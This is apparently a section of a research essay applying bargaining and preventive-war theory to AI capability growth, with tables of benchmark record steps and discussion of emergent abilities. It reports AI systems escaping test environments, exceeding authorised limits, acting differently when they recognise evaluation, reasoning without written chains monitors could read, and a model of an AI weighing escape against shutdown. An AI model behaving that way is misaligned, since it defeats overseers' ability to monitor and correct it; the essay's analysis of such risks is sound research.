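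### The case for long periods

A party that can talk every day may be able to act only once every few months. An intelligence service has to find the evidence, leaders have to agree on what it means, and someone has to carry out the decision. The period that matters to this party is its response time, so it has to compare its position now with its position when it can next act.

In the one-year rise from one third to 0.70, power shifts by about 3 percentage points a month. The shift takes almost nine months to exceed the threshold in Powell's one-period test. A declining side that can act in January but not again until October has to choose between fighting in January and accepting the whole nine months' rise. If both sides know the path of power in advance, the multi-period test already predicts war in this case.

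Response time makes more difference when the path is uncertain. Suppose there is a four in five chance that the rising side's power will continue to 0.70, and a one in five chance that it will stop rising after the first month. A declining side that cannot act again for a year has to go by the average of 0.63, which is high enough for the test to predict immediate war. A side that can act again after a month may do better to wait. It would lose 3 percentage points of power but avoid a needless war if the rise stops. Waiting is worthwhile if the declining side can expect nearly three fifths of the bargaining surplus when the rise stops. In this illustrative calculation, which uses the usual cost of war and discount rate, a long response time turns a possible shift into a reason to fight immediately.

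A slow side also has fewer alternatives to war. Goldstein quotes Levy's argument that a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. The models in the earlier sections leave out most of these responses, so they can underestimate the value of a few extra months.

If the declining side doesn't notice its opponent's rise, the rise gives it no reason to attack, and by the time it finds out, the opponent may already be too strong. The danger of an attack comes from the declining side knowing that this could happen. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies this danger in a game where a state chooses whether to arm and its opponent may be unable to see the choice.

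A state will arm only if the gain is worth the cost. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, the state compares the cost of its investment with the discounted improvement in what it could get from a later war. If we apply this comparison to the continuing stream of benefits used so far, a programme that raises a state's power from one third to 0.70 within a year is worth about seven years of income to that state, provided nobody interferes.

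If an opponent would see a state investing in arms, the state expects arming to provoke an attack, so it does not arm and peace holds. If the investment is hidden, the state may hope to finish arming before anyone can react. Its opponent knows this and may start a preventive war without proof, possibly against a state that is not arming.

How suspicious the declining side must be before it attacks depends on how the sides would share the surplus. With the same values, if the rising side offers everything it can credibly promise, the declining side attacks once it thinks the chance of secret arming is above about 75 percent. That threshold drops to about 7 percent if the rising side makes every offer and keeps the surplus.

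More openness could reassure a rival that a state is not arming, but it could also weaken that state. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have. Fearon believes that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections needed to satisfy Washington because the same access would have helped the United States undermine his regime.

When two states compete over AI, some investments are much easier to see than others. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity but not the algorithms running in it, and that this problem will grow as developers keep their best models internal for longer. Spies in the leading project could provide much of the missing information. Still, a state may notice a new data centre long before it notices a better algorithm, even if both shift power by the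 same amount.

### A shift that takes one decision

Power can also shift a lot without any growth in capability. In the previous section's calculation with first-strike advantages, the whole shift came from one side's decision to make an offer instead of attacking. Powell models this as a game in which one state either attacks or proposes a settlement. If it proposes one, the other state can accept it, attack, or continue the talks. Each state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

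Suppose two states are equally strong and war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute. If striking first brings no advantage, each expects 0.40 of the original total from war, so both prefer any division that gives each between 0.40 and 0.60. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, each needs at least 0.48 to hold back, and the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. If it raises the chance to 63 percent, each needs 0.504, which is more than half, so any division leaves at least one state with a reason to attack.

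An even split would still be better for both sides than a war started by either. They would accept it if they could commit not to attack, but neither can. Israel's air strikes on the morning of 5 June 1967 destroyed most of the Egyptian air force within hours, which shows how much can depend on the first move.

Fearon describes a model by Leventoglu and Slantchev in which a large first-strike advantage prevents the sides from enforcing any agreement until war has destroyed so much that a successful surprise attack is no longer worth it. Peace then becomes possible, even though neither side has learned anything new about the other. Faster communication does not solve this problem, but a change in the weapons or in how vulnerable they are might.

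### Choosing a duration

The length of a bargaining period depends on the question the analyst is asking. If the question is whether the sides can learn enough from refusals to settle, the period is the time between offers. If it is what the rising side can give the other side now, the period lasts until the rising side's credible promises change. If it is whether a promise will hold, the period lasts until either side can reopen the deal. When a first strike would be decisive, a single decision is enough to count as a period.

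When the question is whether AI capability could grow too fast for the side losing power to respond, the best period length is that side's response time, meaning how long it needs to notice the change, decide what to do and act. This applies whether the declining side is a rival state, a government facing a developer, or humans facing AI systems with goals of their own. Modelling a long response time as one long period would be misleading, though, because it would also assume that a faster rising side leaves the declining side alone until the period ends, which the rising side has never promised to do.

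No author seems to have defended a particular length of period for AI. Goldstein explains shifts in power with a first and a second round of bargaining, but does not say how far apart they are. He notes that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, and that the effect on their chance of victory is hard to predict. The essay on competition between states does not divide time into periods.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a fixed time step. In its model, an AI system can comply with human authority or accept a one-time loss to escape it for good. The paper's example uses a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, but gives no unit of time for the step. By the paper's formulas, escape is worthwhile if the loss is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

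If a step is a year, the system has a 1 percent chance of being shut down each year and would give up 49 years of reward to avoid that risk. If a step is a day, the system has a 97 percent chance of being shut down within the year and would give up only 49 days of reward. It would value a reward one year away at less than 3 percent of a reward today, which fits poorly with Saklakov's description of the system as far-sighted.

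In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni divides time by what the bargainers know instead of into fixed steps. His model concerns two AI systems that can commit themselves to procedures for making and answering demands. The bargaining phase starts when each knows which procedure the other has chosen. In the phase before that, they can prepare, make partial commitments or close the channels through which they would learn of each other's commitments, and their messages may take time to arrive. Either phase could last seconds or years.

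## Does AI capability grow smoothly or in steps?

A side that needs months to respond is in more danger if AI capability can jump in a day. Developers release new models on particular dates, so the public record always shows capability rising in steps. The length of a bargaining period depends on how large those steps are and whether capability also rose in steps inside the laboratories before outsiders saw it.

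Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

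### How large the steps are

The table lists every model that set a record between September 2024 and 1 September 2026, the date of Epoch's data. The last three columns are new calculations, which use 14/12 points, or about 1.2, as a month of trend growth.

| Model | Release date | Score | Step above the old record | Step in months of trend growth | Days since the old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
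| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 42 |
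| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 47 |

The median step was 2.3 points, or two months of growth, and the median wait between steps was 55 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a similar wait in an earlier edition of the index, where the lead changed 17 times after February 2024 and models typically held it for about seven weeks.

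The two steps in late 2024 stand out. Until then, the best models had been improving by 6 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini added 13 months of growth in a day, and o1 added another 12 months' worth three months later. o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini, also beat the old record, by almost 6 points.

GPT-4 was probably a larger step still. It scored 126 in March 2023, while the versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released later that year scored between 113 and 118. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for a third as long.

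Most of the steps since 2025 are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch also recalculates every score as it adds models and tests. In an earlier edition, Fable 5 scored slightly less than GPT-5.5 Pro, so it did not set a record. The 2024 steps are more certain, because the intervals for o1-mini and o1 do not overlap.

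The newest scores are further from the trend. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, uses a later edition of Epoch's data in which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives its release date as 9 November. Epoch's September projection for that week was 168, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of that range. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4 scores 122 in the later edition instead of 126. The 11-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 also isn't evidence of a single step, because other leading models came out in between.

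### One developer's own steps

Competition makes the overall record smoother than any one developer's progress. The next table applies the same calculation to Anthropic alone. It starts from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 134.3, and includes each model that beat Anthropic's previous best.

| Model | Score | Step (points) | Step in months of trend growth | Days since Anthropic's previous best |
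|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 12 |

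Anthropic's steps averaged 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the overall record. The clearest example is Fable 5, which raised the overall record by less than a point but Anthropic's own best by almost five, twelve days after the company's previous release. A government that deals with a single developer therefore faces larger jumps than someone who follows the whole industry.

Two competing states would watch the gap between their best models, and either state can change it suddenly. On 15 July 2026, the best American model was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch's index. The next day, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the American lead fell to about 5 points, although no American model had changed.

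### Steps matter less to a slow side

How much these steps matter depends on how long the declining side takes to respond. For each length of time, the table below shows the smallest and largest rise in the record over any period of that length between September 2024 and September 2026.

| Time needed to respond | Smallest rise | Largest rise | Rise on the 14-point trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
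| 3 months | 0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| 12 months | 11.5 | 18.4 | 14.0 |

A side that can act within a month may see no capability growth in that month, or five months' worth at once. A side that needs a year to act sees between 80 and 130 percent of a year's trend growth, whatever the release dates. For that side, growth is close to smooth, and the main problem is its speed.

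A change in the trend would affect a slow side much more than any single release would. From August to October 2026, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after it, on Anthropic's own version of the index. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The difference of 14 points a year is about twice the largest step in either table.

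METR could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of lasting faster growth. It roughly guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. If better models speed up work on the next ones, growth could keep accelerating. Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, whom Globaia cites, point out that a one-time jump, for instance from one bigger training run, fits the data equally well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. When it added other developers' models, the speedup fell to 1.4 times, which might mean that Anthropic was partly catching up.

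### What makes growth uneven, and what smooths it

Some of the unevenness comes from how developers build models. A developer trains a large model over an extended run, then tests it and chooses a release date. We have not verified how long a typical run takes, but the calculations in this section do not depend on it.

Testing and security work add more delay. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, while it strengthened security and monitoring.

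Rivals' releases split some of these steps into smaller ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 days before OpenAI's o3, and Gemini 3 Pro 23 days before GPT-5.2 Pro. Without those Google releases, o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro would have raised the record by 4.4 and 4.8 points in single steps. This effect is limited because OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records in the first table.

Using more computing power to run a model also provides levels of capability between those of successive models. OpenAI sells Pro versions that spend more computing on each answer. On the day of release, the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored between 1.8 and 3.0 points more than the ordinary ones. A customer willing to pay for them was about two months ahead of one who wasn't. Users can also run many copies at once. In one project Mediasat describes, about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's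 Last Theorem in a form a computer can check.

Developers also keep updating models after release, though the gains are uneven. Two updates to GPT-4o raised its score by only 0.6 points in six months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained 5.9 points between April and August 2026 without a change of name, as much as the difference between o1-mini and o1.

Better tools can suddenly improve a model's performance without any change to the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra's score on it rose from 63 to 99 percent when testers changed the software connecting the model to the test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. An outsider who knows only which model a developer has can therefore underestimate what that model can do.

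### METR's time horizons

The other main public record is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

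The best horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. In a January 2026 update that introduced a new set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 131 days since 2023. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days.

METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes its estimates for the latest models unreliable. The older estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. The January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut those of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent, although none of these models had changed.

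The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster growth since 2024 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes this growth to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They could do this cheaply while it was a small part of their computing spending, but not indefinitely. METR's autumn review of Anthropic gives this argument little support so far. It found faster progress and no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, though it covers only one company and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

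Whether a release counts as a step can depend on whether it is measured by Epoch's index or METR's time horizons. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The OpenAI model set the record on Epoch's index, but its time horizon was about six and a half hours, no longer than that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, 82 percent longer than GPT-5.2's.

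Even that large step is smaller for users who need more reliability. The longest tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete 80 percent of the time took a human 70 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for GPT-5.2, an increase of only 27 percent. Someone who can check the output and try again gains more from such a release than someone who needs the model to succeed the first time.

### What insiders see and outsiders don't

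Both records date a model from its release. A developer usually has the model earlier and may give it to selected customers before releasing it to everyone. The capability available to the developer, to those customers and to the public can therefore grow differently over time.

Suppose capability inside a laboratory rises steadily by 14 points a year. The developer releases its best model every two months, each time after two months of testing. Outsiders then see capability rise in steps of 2.3 points, and they are always two to four months behind. If the developer cancels one release, the next step is twice as high and outsiders fall up to six months behind, even though capability inside the laboratory has kept rising at the same rate.

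Anthropic's releases in spring 2026 followed this pattern. In April the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs. Other customers got Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, which raised the score of Anthropic's best public model by 1.0 and 1.8 points. In June they got Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. The best public score rose almost five points in twelve days, but Glasswing partners had used a model of this class for at least two months.

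The effects also reached outsiders suddenly. Epoch counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Mythos caused much of the increase.

Public access to AI capability can also shrink. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the public lost capability that the company still had.

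OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to some organisations in early September and to paying users and software developers over the following days, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, so for most users the model brought a smaller step in cybersecurity than in other fields. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists less restricted access later.

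OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan for an October release after the model, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Outsiders could compare it only with September's model, while people inside the company had seen at least one version in between.

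The capability that the public gets from Fable 5.2 depends on the subject. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has restrictions on cybersecurity and biology that Mythos lacks, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and that model was already more than five months old when Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic can change the gap between public users and vetted organisations without training a new model. Fable 5.2's filters block about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's, so the public gained some capability from the filter change alone.

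Insiders can follow progress month by month, while outsiders may learn about half a year of it at once. Anthropic measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude led, meaning that Claude did most of a task and a person approved the result. The share was 1 percent in March 2026, then 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent in the months through August. Anthropic published these figures in September. They depend partly on Claude's own ratings. Even the monthly figures include a jump, from 3 percent in April to 12 percent in May.

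Specialist forecasters were surprised too. After METR published its findings about Anthropic in November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even its most bullish member had put the chance of such a pace below 4 percent. The pace had built up over the previous year.

This affects each pair of bargainers differently. Two states may each know their own developers' progress but see only the other's releases. A government can learn more about a developer by testing models before release, as the UK institute does. Between humans and AI systems with goals of their own, what counts is capability inside the laboratory, because a model can act before anyone releases it. According to Standart, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into systems at another company, Hugging Face,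 and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played the main part.

### Steps that an average score hides

An average across many tests can rise smoothly while one ability jumps. For example, in the figures noze reproduces from OpenAI's launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on a general index by the company Artificial Analysis, barely above the 60.9 of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet it reached 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's preferred software.

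It also did unexpectedly well at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its time horizon on such tasks is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tests. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so the ability arrived years earlier than they expected. This ability could matter a great deal to the balance between humans and AI systems, because humans cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down.

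The opposite mistake is also possible, because a small improvement in general capability can look like a leap on a single test. Epoch AI finds that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as general capability rises. On the steep part of the curve, a gain of one or two points on the index can turn a low score into a high one, while near the top even a large gain barely changes the score.

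A record of best scores does not show changes in cost. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports results from a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Fable 5.2 scored 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as September's Astra, but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. Sol set no record, but within three months someone with a fixed budget could run about six times as many tasks at about the same level.

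Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. If a model holds back during tests, its scores could stay flat while its capability rises, and outsiders would discover the increase only when the model acted.

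## When does a gradual rise in capability produce a sudden change in power?

Epoch's index measures how well AI models do on tests, but the bargaining models depend on power, meaning the chance of winning a conflict. Capability can rise steadily for years with little effect on power, and then change it almost completely within months. How fast power changes depends on how strongly the odds of winning respond to each extra point of capability, and on how soon the side with the capability can use it.

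### Small concessions and sudden jumps

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) makes the best-known argument that gradual shifts are safe. It introduced the territory game that Powell later discussed. In each period one state, the proposer, takes whatever share of a territory it likes, and the other state accepts or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on what each state held one period earlier, because the proposer has not had time to turn its latest gain into military strength.

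The states never fight if small gains in territory change the odds of winning a war only slightly, because each demand leaves the other state no worse off than war would. In Fearon's simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the proposer gains c(1 − δ)² of the territory in every period, where c is the other state's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. If c equals two and a half years of income from the whole territory and δ is 0.96 per year, the proposer gains 0.4 percent of the territory each year. If the other state starts with half the territory, it would lose all of it in about 125 years without a war.

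If land brought no military advantage, the proposer could take 10 percent at once and would then stop. Because it does, the proposer needs about 25 years to gain as much. The yearly loss is almost the same with monthly periods as with yearly ones, provided the costs and discounting are converted too. Fearon notes that a period in this game has to cover both the time a state needs to answer an offer and the time it needs to exploit a gain militarily.

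The concessions end without war, but where they end depends on how much a small gain near an even split changes the odds of winning. If the odds change by less than the gain itself, the states approach a roughly equal division and stay there. If they change by more, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse, and the side that starts out clearly weaker loses nearly everything.

A jump in the odds of winning a war, such as control of a mountain pass can bring, may break this pattern if one state is dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than keep its present share forever. Fearon finds that even a tiny jump can then cause war between patient states. Powell corrects this result for the case where war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, showing that the size of the jump needed depends on who makes the offers.

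In an example using Powell's formulas, two states are equally strong, but one holds only 35 percent of the territory. War would destroy a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2), so the state with less territory expects 40 percent from fighting and is dissatisfied. If it makes the offers, a jump of about 1.3 percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to cause war. If its opponent makes the offers, the jump has to be about 26 points, close to Powell's general threshold of d/(1 − d), or 25 points. The side that makes the offers keeps the bargaining surplus, so the opponent can lose more power in this case before war becomes its better choice.

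This game fits AI when the sides bargain over a source of capability that one can give the other, such as computing capacity. Goldstein gives another example, a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves, where even limited permission would shift some power. The game fits capability growth from research much less well, because research continues whether or not the declining side concedes anything.

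### How steep is the curve from capability to power?

The following illustration assumes that capability rises by 15 index points a year and that power follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−k(C − C₀)))

Here C is the rising side's capability, C₀ is the level at which it has an even chance of winning, and k is the steepness of the curve. Power rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as C increases by 4.4/k index points. The table gives the time this takes and the largest change in power over any one month or any six months.

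| Steepness (k) per index point | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 | Largest rise in one month | Largest rise in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 months | 55 points | over 99 points |
| 1 | 3.5 months | 30 points | 95 points |
| 0.3 | 12 months | 9 points | 51 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 years | 3 points | 19 points |
| 0.03 | 9.8 years | 1 point | 6 points |

Capability grows at the same rate in every row. Nobody has measured the steepness, k, for any of the three pairs of bargainers, and the values here produce anything from a crisis that is over in weeks to a change that takes a decade. If capability grew by 29 points a year, the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic, the times would only halve. Our ignorance about the steepness therefore matters more than most disagreements about the pace of AI progress.

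A steep curve is more dangerous when capability rises in separate releases. The median record-setting release added 2.3 index points. If the developer's power depends on its latest release, a release of that size can raise its power by 25 points in a day only if k, the steepness of the curve, is above about 0.44. With a k of 0.1, the same release raises power by at most 6 points.

A gentler curve gives the declining side more time but may not prevent war. With the usual cost of war and discount rate, and a starting power of 0.1, the multi-period test predicts war in every row of the table. It predicts no war only when k is below about 0.012. At that value, power takes 25 years to rise to 0.9.

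The motive for a preventive war can also appear long before the shift is visible. If both sides know the curve and war is unavoidable, the start condition implies that the declining side should attack once the rising side's power reaches about 0.7 percent with a k of 0.1, or 0.07 percent with a k of 1. In the second case, power reaches 10 percent only four months later. A government that looked only at present power would see almost no threat when, according to the model, it was already a mistake to wait.

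For two states, C must be the gap between their capabilities, because progress they both make at the same pace changes neither's odds. If the leader gains 3 points a year on its rival instead of 15, every duration in the table becomes five times as long. Theft of the leader's best model would close the gap suddenly.

### Goldstein's case for a sudden shift

Goldstein argues that power will shift quickly and discontinuously between humans and AI systems with goals of their own. His reasons are scaling laws, emergent abilities and self-improvement.

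Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as developers use more data and computing power. The improvement has followed a regular curve over many orders of magnitude, so Goldstein expects developers to keep paying for larger models and the models to keep getting stronger. This supports his claim that power will shift, but the regular curve is evidence against sudden change, at least in prediction errors. Self-improvement could accelerate growth, but growth can accelerate without a sudden jump.

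His argument for discontinuity therefore rests mainly on emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. He compares them to shifts that Levy says increased the danger of war, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. The railway is a good example of a threshold. Russia had been building it since 1891, but a gap at Lake Baikal still slowed troop movements when Japan attacked in February 1904. Closing that gap was about to increase Russia's military power much faster than the previous years of steady construction had.

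Goldstein also cites Fearon's 1996 result to suggest that rational sides could keep reaching bargains during a continuous shift in power. But that result covers only shifts caused by concessions, so Goldstein's contrast between safe continuous growth and dangerous jumps is weaker for AI systems that become stronger through research.

A very steep curve would also be a problem for Goldstein's account because it would narrow the range of capability in which his bargaining model applies. He limits the model to AI systems of roughly human-level power, since much weaker systems pose little threat and much stronger ones have no need to bargain, and he describes this middle range as wide. With a k of 1, each side has at least a one in ten chance of winning across only 4.4 index points, less than the gain from two median record-setting releases. Humans and AI systems might pass through that range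 before agreeing on how to negotiate.

### Are emergent abilities real jumps?

Goldstein relies on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of cases. GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then improved sharply. On a test of word meanings, neither GPT-3 nor DeepMind's Chinchilla beat random guessing at any size. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might be the problem, but Google's PaLM later beat guessing because it was larger, without the design changes they proposed.

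These jumps are measured against model size, not time. Google used roughly ten times as much computing power to train the PaLM model that beat guessing as it used for the next smaller one. If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months. An ability that seems to appear all at once on such a chart could have emerged gradually over most of that time if someone had trained the models in between.

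In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that even the jumps on these charts come from the researchers' choice of metric. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly, its chance of getting them all right can stay near zero and then climb steeply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that a pass-or-fail test measures the chance that a continuous underlying score exceeds a threshold, and that this chance can change sharply while the score changes gradually.

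Wei and colleagues had already found part of this effect. On six of their tasks, small models were improving on a finer measure, the probability they gave to the correct answer, while their accuracy was still close to chance. They thought this explained the jumps only partly, because similar jumps occur on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue.

Some conflicts are themselves pass-or-fail tests, which makes the metric explanation less reassuring for bargaining. An attacker who completes 29 of the 30 steps needed to take over a network may gain nothing. The table shows how the chance of completing all 30 steps depends on the chance of completing each one, assuming the steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt.

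| Chance of completing each step | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 85% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 90% | 4% | 35% |
| 95% | 21% | 91% |
| 98% | 55% | over 99% |
| 99% | 74% | over 99% |

An improvement from 85 to 95 percent per step would look unremarkable on a finely graded test, but it takes an attacker with ten attempts from probable failure to probable success. In this case, extra attempts move the threshold to a lower level of skill without smoothing it out. A defender who notices the first attempt and fixes the weakness would remove much of the advantage of having more attempts, and the outcome of a long war with many separate contests would depend less on any single threshold.

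More recent work suggests that the choice of metric does not fully explain some jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by prediction error instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error fell below a specific value, and then they improved. This pattern held even with a continuous metric.

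The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed small models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, using ten differently initialised models of each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, a model's probability for the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions, usually less than 1 percent of the training run apart. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing of the jump varied at random between otherwise identical models.

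Baherwani and colleagues also traced each jump to the model learning which earlier words to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump restored most of the missing ability. This is good evidence that a single skill can appear abruptly during training, but it comes from narrow tasks and from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The leading models' overall prediction error falls smoothly because it averages over a very large number of skills.

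Sharp changes can still be predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covers four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. It uses general measures of capability to predict where stronger models would start to succeed on these tasks. The predictions were often quite accurate, even though they were fitted only to models that did poorly. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

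The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Goldstein's. Individual abilities can appear abruptly, but general capability mostly grows gradually, so power will jump only if a conflict depends on one missing ability or on a long chain of steps. Better forecasts of such a jump would give the declining side time to strengthen its defences or negotiate, but also a reason for preventive war.

### From capability to use

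A capable model gives its owner power only once the owner can use it, and the time this takes varies widely. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but they supplied only about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and did not reach half until about 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit from the motors. Firms that adopt AI similarly have to connect it to their own data, decide who checks its output and change existing jobs.

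Supply can limit use even when the user is eager. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two in August, but it still had only about a dozen in mid-1947. Likewise, a state or company with the best AI model can run only as many copies as its chips and electricity allow, and it has to divide them among military work, research and paying customers.

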